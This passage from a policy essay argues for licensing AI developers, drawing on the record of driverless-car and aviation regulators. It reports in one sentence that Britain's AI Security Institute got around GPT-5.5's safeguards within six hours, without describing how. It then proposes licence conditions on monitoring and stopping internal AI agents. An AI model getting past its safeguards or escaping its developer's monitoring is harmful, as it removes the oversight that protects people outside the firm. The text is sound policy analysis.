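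Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute found a way around the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem before release, but the institute could not properly test the final version. The public had to rely on OpenAI's statement, much as Texas relies on Tesla's statement that the Cybercab complies with federal law.

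R Street worries that caution can itself do harm, and the driverless-car record partly supports this because Waymo's cars are much safer than human drivers. The more serious problem is that a licensing body would need something to measure. NHTSA had no accepted way to judge GM's software and never decided the company's petitions. An AI agency that required developers to prove their models safe could end up in the same position, or it could start approving everything to clear the backlog.

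A license could instead depend on things an agency can check now. It could require the developer to monitor every agent it runs internally, show that it can stop them all, report incidents on time and give evaluators the access they need. Existing agencies would still decide which jobs agents may do in their fields. Similarly, the FAA certifies an aircraft's design separately from the company that flies it.

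Somebody would still have to decide what happens when the evidence is unclear, the first question in Smith's comparison of driving and AI. The FAA keeps a drone on the ground until its operator has justified flying it, while NHTSA lets a car carry passengers during an investigation. The pump manufacturer's agent can reasonably keep working until somebody finds a fault, because a spending cap limits the losses, most of which would fall on the firm. But a developer that runs thousands of agents with internet access could harm people unconnected to it, so it should have to keep those agents offline unless it can show that its monitoring works.
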